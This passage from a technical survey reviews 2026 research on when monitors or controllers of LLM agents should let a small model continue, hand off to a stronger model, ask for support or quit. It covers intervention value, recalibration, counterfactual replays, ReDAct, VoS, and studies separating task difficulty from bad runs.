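The full set of 202 tasks was a better test than the pilot. Adding a warning raised the success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%, and undoing the last action raised it to at most 7.9%. With the pilot's values of r and d, the formula would have predicted a gain of about 8 points, so the pilot was right about the direction of the effect but overestimated its size.

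One reason may be that d is hard to measure in an agent that rarely succeeds, since one pass through 50 tasks gives only five or six successes that an intervention could spoil. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks and a safety margin above the threshold. They also advise against intervening in the first two steps.

### Intervention value

A pilot can show whether a monitor helps on average, but the monitor still needs a rule for when to step in. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibration Is Not Control* that the chance of failure is the wrong basis for this rule, because two situations with the same risk can call for opposite actions.

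Suppose a household agent faces two situations, and in each it has an 82% chance of failing if it continues. It can also hand the task to a stronger model or quit. Success scores 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and handing off subtracts 0.05 from the score. The expected score for continuing is therefore 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64 in both situations.

In the first situation, the agent has searched the wrong rooms but has plenty of steps left. The stronger model would succeed 90% of the time, so handing off is worth 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.75. In the second, few steps remain and the stronger model would succeed only 10% of the time, so handing off is worth −0.85. The agent should hand off the first task and quit the second.

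A rule based only on the risk of failure has to treat the two cases alike. If they are equally common, always handing off averages −0.05, so the best such rule is to quit in both, which scores 0. A controller that could tell them apart would average 0.375.

Zhang and colleagues define the *intervention value* Q_i(x) as the expected utility of intervention i in situation x, including its costs. Its *advantage* is

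τ_i(x) = Q_i(x) − Q_continue(x).

If the only options are to continue or intervene, the controller should intervene when intervening has the higher expected utility. If it can also quit or choose among several interventions, it should compare the expected utility of every option. The probability of failure describes only what happens if the agent continues.

In the flight-booking example, too, the right choice depends on how accurate the helper is, which can vary from case to case.

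Suppose the program is 90% sure of each of two bookings, with the same payoffs as before. In the first it is unsure of the meeting time, which the customer gets right 99% of the time, and in the second it is unsure of the visa rules, which she gets right 70% of the time. Asking her is worth 7.9 in the first case and −24 in the second, while booking without asking is worth −1 in both. The program should ask about the first booking and not make the second.

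### Learning to defer

Zhang and colleagues describe *learning to defer* as research on how a system should divide decisions between itself and an expert, with the expert's performance included in the training objective. Two of the main works are *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) and *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020). Such a system can learn to keep a difficult case if the expert would do even worse on it. KnowNo, by contrast, asks a person for help whenever several plans remain plausible and assumes that the person will choose correctly.

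This approach needs evidence of how well the expert would have done. For a single image, an expert can label the same example that the system classified. But in an agent's run, nobody knows whether a handoff would have worked unless someone takes over at that point.

### Why recalibration doesn't help

Recalibrating the failure score can't solve the problem of the two household tasks. Let g(x) be the score and T a continuous, strictly increasing recalibration. Take any rule that intervenes when g(x) > t. Because T preserves order,

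g(x) > t exactly when T(g(x)) > T(t).

A threshold of T(t) on the recalibrated score therefore leads to intervention in exactly the same situations.

The reverse also holds. If a threshold s on the new score lies within the range of T, then by continuity s = T(t) for some t, so the rule is the same as using threshold t on the old score. If s lies outside that range, the rule always intervenes or never does, and a threshold on the old score can do the same. The two scores therefore allow the same threshold policies, and the best policy is equally good for both. The argument also covers rules with several thresholds, such as one for handing off and another for quitting, as long as the order of the actions is fixed.

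Recalibration can still improve decisions if the designer fixes the threshold in advance from the costs, as in the flight-booking example, but not if the designer can choose the best threshold. Two situations with the same score before recalibration also have the same score afterwards.

### Replaying a task from the same point

An ordinary log shows only the result of the action the agent took. If it handed off a task and the stronger model succeeded, the log doesn't show whether the agent would have succeeded alone. Zhang and colleagues obtained the missing outcomes in simulations they could restart:

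1. They let an agent attempt a task and picked a point in its run.
2. They restarted the task and repeated the agent's actions up to that point, keeping the copy only if it matched the original at every step.
3. From there, they recorded the result of each option, such as continuing, handing off and quitting.

The results show which option was best at each point. They can also be used to calculate a controller's *regret*, the average difference between the best result and the result of the option it chose. The finished controller picks an option based on the run so far, without trying out the options first.

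Each option normally ran only once, so one could look best by chance. When the researchers repeated continuing and handing off five times at each of 72 points in ALFWorld, the best option changed at only three.

Collecting both continuations took about twice as long as collecting one. In a separate test with four options, a quarter of the extra continuations gave 92% of the improvement, as long as the researchers chose the ones whose results were hardest to predict.

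### Changing only the training label

The main experiment used ALFWorld and two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The helper was an expert planner built into the simulation. Zhang and colleagues trained several predictors with the same 26 measurements of the run and the same statistical method. The predictors differed only in their label, the quantity each learned to estimate.

| Training label | Regret |
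|---|---|
| Whether the agent fails | 0.513 |
| Utility of continuing | 0.451 |
| Whether the expert succeeds | 0.124 |
| Advantage of the expert over continuing | 0.152 |
| Utility of handing off to the expert | 0.094 |
| Utilities of continuing and handing off, separately | 0.069 |

Every row except the last used the same kind of two-threshold rule. Changing the label from failure to the utility of handing off reduced regret from 0.51 to 0.09.

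The advantage did slightly worse than the utility because it can't show when to quit. An advantage of 0.2 could mean that handing off raises utility from 0.5 to 0.7 or from −0.8 to −0.6. In the second case, quitting is better than either.

The replays also show why a threshold on failure risk did so badly. Among situations with a failure score above 0.7, handing off was best in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds were mixed along the scale. When Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agent's stated confidence, its calibration error fell from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. Another method, isotonic regression, increased the failure score's regret from 0.358 to 0.462. The proof doesn't cover this method because it can give different scores the same value.

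Predicting only the expert's performance worked partly because, with this expert, the agent usually couldn't finish tasks that the expert couldn't. A low predicted value for handing off was therefore also a reason to quit. In tests where the expert took just two or three steps and then stopped, only the predictor that estimated both utilities still did better than the failure label.

### Fewer handoffs and more successes

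Zhang and colleagues then replaced the expert with a real language model, GPT-5.4, and tested their controllers on 300 new ALFWorld tasks. After each step, the controller could let the small model continue, hand off the rest of the task, or quit.

| Policy | Handed off | Succeeded | Failed | Quit | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 0% | 24% | 76% | 0% | −0.719 |
| Always hand off | 100% | 40% | 60% | 0% | −0.391 |
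| Use failure risk | 48% | 37% | 36% | 27% | −0.146 |
| Use predicted results of each option | 35% | 45% | 27% | 28% | 0.020 |

The controller trained on the results of each option handed off less often and succeeded more often than the one that used failure risk. It also succeeded more often than a policy of always handing off, presumably because the small model completed some tasks that GPT-5.4 didn't. It had higher utility than the failure-risk controller in all six groups of 50 tasks.

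The better controller not only had a different training label but also used all the measurements of the run instead of a single score. Some of its advantage may also come from better decisions about when to quit, rather than when to hand off. On the study's measure, it barely beat quitting after the first step, which would have scored −0.010, partly because the measure subtracts as much for a failure as it adds for a success. If only steps and handoffs were penalized, the better controller would score 0.29, while the failure-risk controller and always handing off would each score 0.21.

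The gains were much smaller outside ALFWorld. The table shows how much regret fell when a controller trained on the results of each option replaced one based on failure risk.

| Test | Help available | Reduction in regret |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Expert takes over | 0.396 |
| ScienceWorld, simulated science tasks | Three correct steps | 0.076 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | Same model checks its answer | 0.029 |
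| HotpotQA | Same model checks its answer | 0.019 |

The last result could be due to chance. A weak helper may explain the small gain in mathematics. With a helper that always gave the right answer, the gain in mathematics rose from 0.028 to 0.127, but the gain on HotpotQA rose only from 0.043 to 0.052. The strong results are therefore concentrated in one simulated environment. The agents were also models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger agents may fail in different ways and leave a helper less to fix.

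### Calling a stronger model when a small one is unsure

Several other systems from 2026 hand off single steps instead of whole tasks. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) has a small model propose each action. If the proposal's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the small model found the words it chose, is above a threshold, a larger model chooses the action instead. The researchers set the threshold on 100 practice tasks so that the small model would have deferred about five times per task.

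On 400 ALFWorld tasks, deferring gave these results:

| System | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone (Qwen3-80B) | 68.3% | $9 |
| Defers to GPT-5.2 at random | 77.0% | $14 |
| Defers to GPT-5.2 when perplexity is high | 80.8% | $16 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | $45 |

The system did at least as well as GPT-5.2 working alone, with about 15% as many calls to GPT-5.2. But random deferral provided 8.7 of the 12.5 points gained over the small model. Only the other 3.8 points depend on knowing when the small model is unsure, and a difference of that size could be due to chance in this test. Piatrashyn and colleagues also found that deferrals became more frequent late in ALFWorld tasks, because the small model grew less certain as it got further off course. By then, the larger model may have less chance of rescuing the task.

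Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, tested whether uncertainty can be used to choose when to correct an agent. They replayed 1,864 runs and tried four kinds of correction after every step except the last, producing about 82,000 alternative endings. On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, measures of uncertainty identified failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But the measures that did this best weren't the best at finding the step where a correction would help. For one agent, the measures' rankings on these two tasks had a correlation of −0.41. Correcting successful runs at a random step lowered their completion rate by an average of up to 32 points.

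Their system, VoS, learns from these endings how much a correction at each step is likely to help. It sets its threshold to limit the share of successful runs it disturbs. The table compares it with ReDAct's approach when both had to decide during the run. WebShop is a simulated online store.

| Test | Agent | No correction | ReDAct | VoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Gemma | 69.0 | 69.4 | 73.6 |
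| AppWorld | Qwen | 65.5 | 64.3 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma | 74.5 | 76.1 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen | 52.5 | 69.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop | Gemma | 66.7 | 68.6 | 72.6 |
| WebShop | Qwen | 62.5 | 64.2 | 65.6 |

VoS did better in every row, which supports training on the results of interventions. The largest improvement, for Qwen in ALFWorld, is the weakest evidence about timing, because always correcting the agent scored 69.0. Outside ALFWorld, VoS scored an average of 3.7 points higher than no correction.

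### Asking for support under a constraint

VoS limits how often it disturbs a run that would have succeeded. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*, instead limit how often an agent misses useful help. Their aim is to ask for support as rarely as possible while keeping

P(agent acts alone | support would have helped) ≤ ε.

They prove that the best policy is to ask for support whenever the probability that it will help is above a threshold. Since every request counts the same, the agent should start with the requests most likely to help.

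Suppose an agent has 100 tasks. Support has an 80% chance of helping on each of 10 tasks, a 20% chance on each of 30 and a 5% chance on each of the other 60, so it would help on an average of 8 + 6 + 3 = 17 tasks. If the agent asks for support only on the 40 tasks where it is most likely to help, it misses an average of 3 of those 17, or 18%. If it chose tasks at random, it would have to ask for support on about 82 of them to miss as few.

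An agent doesn't know these probabilities at first, and it only learns whether support would have helped when it asks. Kiyani and colleagues therefore have it ask occasionally even when its estimate is below the threshold. Suppose it does so 10% of the time, with a target of 10% missed support and a step size of 0.01. If support proves useful in one of these random checks, the threshold falls by 0.08. If support proves useful when the estimate was already above the threshold, the threshold rises by only 0.001. The drop is larger partly because each random check represents about ten similar cases, most of which the agent didn't check.

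With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, this method requested support much less often than the model did when it decided for itself, without missing useful support more often. The tests covered medical diagnosis, household planning, mathematics and database questions.

For questions with a definite answer, however, support counts as useful under the constraint only if it corrects a wrong answer. Support that turns a right answer into a wrong one counts the same as support that changes nothing. That is reasonable for a reliable database, but the method would not specifically guard against interventions like those that harmed MiniMax.

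*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) sets limits on both results and cost. In its setup, a small model runs on a local device and can call a larger one in the cloud. A probe of the small model's internal states stops its reasoning once its choice of action appears settled. The system then calls the larger model if the action's perplexity is above a threshold. Stopping early is meant to save computation and to prevent further reasoning from making the small model more confident in a bad choice, which would lower the perplexity and prevent a call to the larger model.

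They test many combinations of the two thresholds on practice tasks. A combination passes if the tests give 90% confidence that average reward is above a chosen minimum and that the agent calls the cloud on no more than 70% of steps. In tests of question answering, programming and household planning, the system used 43% to 65% less reasoning than versions that only deferred.

If no combination passes, the agent runs without calling the larger model. Farzaneh and Simeone call this default conservative because it can't exceed the limit on cloud calls. But it may leave the small model alone with tasks that nobody has shown it can do well enough. When mistakes have serious consequences, refusing the task or always calling the larger model would be safer.

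### Hard tasks or bad runs

All these systems need information about the current run, and a high AUROC is weak evidence that they have it. Most of the comparisons behind an AUROC are between runs of different tasks, so a predictor, like Hathidara's agent, can score well by recognizing hard tasks.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the same agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the first task a 10% risk of failure and every run of the second 90%. Its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.9, although it uses no information about any particular run. Within either task, its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

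Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, found a similar result in real runs. They studied seven models on 500 programming problems and tried to predict failure from the first 20 steps. A score based only on how many other models had failed the problem had an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors based on the agent's work reached about 0.62. Adding those predictors to information about the problem and the model made no measurable difference.

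Even for runs of the same problem, the predictions seemed to depend more on which model produced a run than on the run itself. The predictors ranked a pair correctly 68% to 69% of the time when the weaker of the two models had failed, but only 42% of the time, worse than guessing, when the stronger one had failed.

Each cause of failure calls for a different response. A problem that is too hard for any model is a reason to stop or ask a person, and a weak model is a reason to switch to a stronger one. Trying again with the same model helps only if this particular run has gone wrong.

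Suppose half of all problems are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. A monitor that recognizes only hard problems will catch 90% of the failures. But a retry after one of its warnings will succeed 10% of the time, compared with 90% for a retry after a failure it misses.

Bad runs are common enough to make retries worthwhile. In repeated attempts by two older Llama models, Shi and Assunção attribute 42% of the variation in results to differences between runs of the same model on the same problem. Choosing a model for each problem based on past results added only 0.09 points on new runs. Handing every failure to a second model added 6.9 points in the main data, but it also gave the agents a second attempt.

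Stopping a run early is worthwhile only with much better predictions than current monitors provide. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that the AUROC within a task must reach about 0.84 to 0.93. Early in a run, the monitors they tested reached 0.50 to 0.55, though predictions improved later and were better for weaker agents. With a fixed budget, choosing which tasks to use it on worked better than stopping runs that looked bad.

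The two studies share an author. Shi and Assunção mostly tested simple predictors on one set of programming problems, so other monitors may do better. The critic in *The Intervention Paradox* may have the same weakness, because its AUROC of 0.94 combines runs from 21 test tasks.

Recognizing hard tasks is more useful for handoffs than for retries. The measurements in *Calibration Is Not Control* include the type of household task, so the paper's controller may have learned which tasks the stronger model can finish. That would help it decide whether to hand off, but it doesn't show that the controller can recognize a bad run. Testing that requires several runs of the same task by the same agent, and public leaderboards usually record only one.
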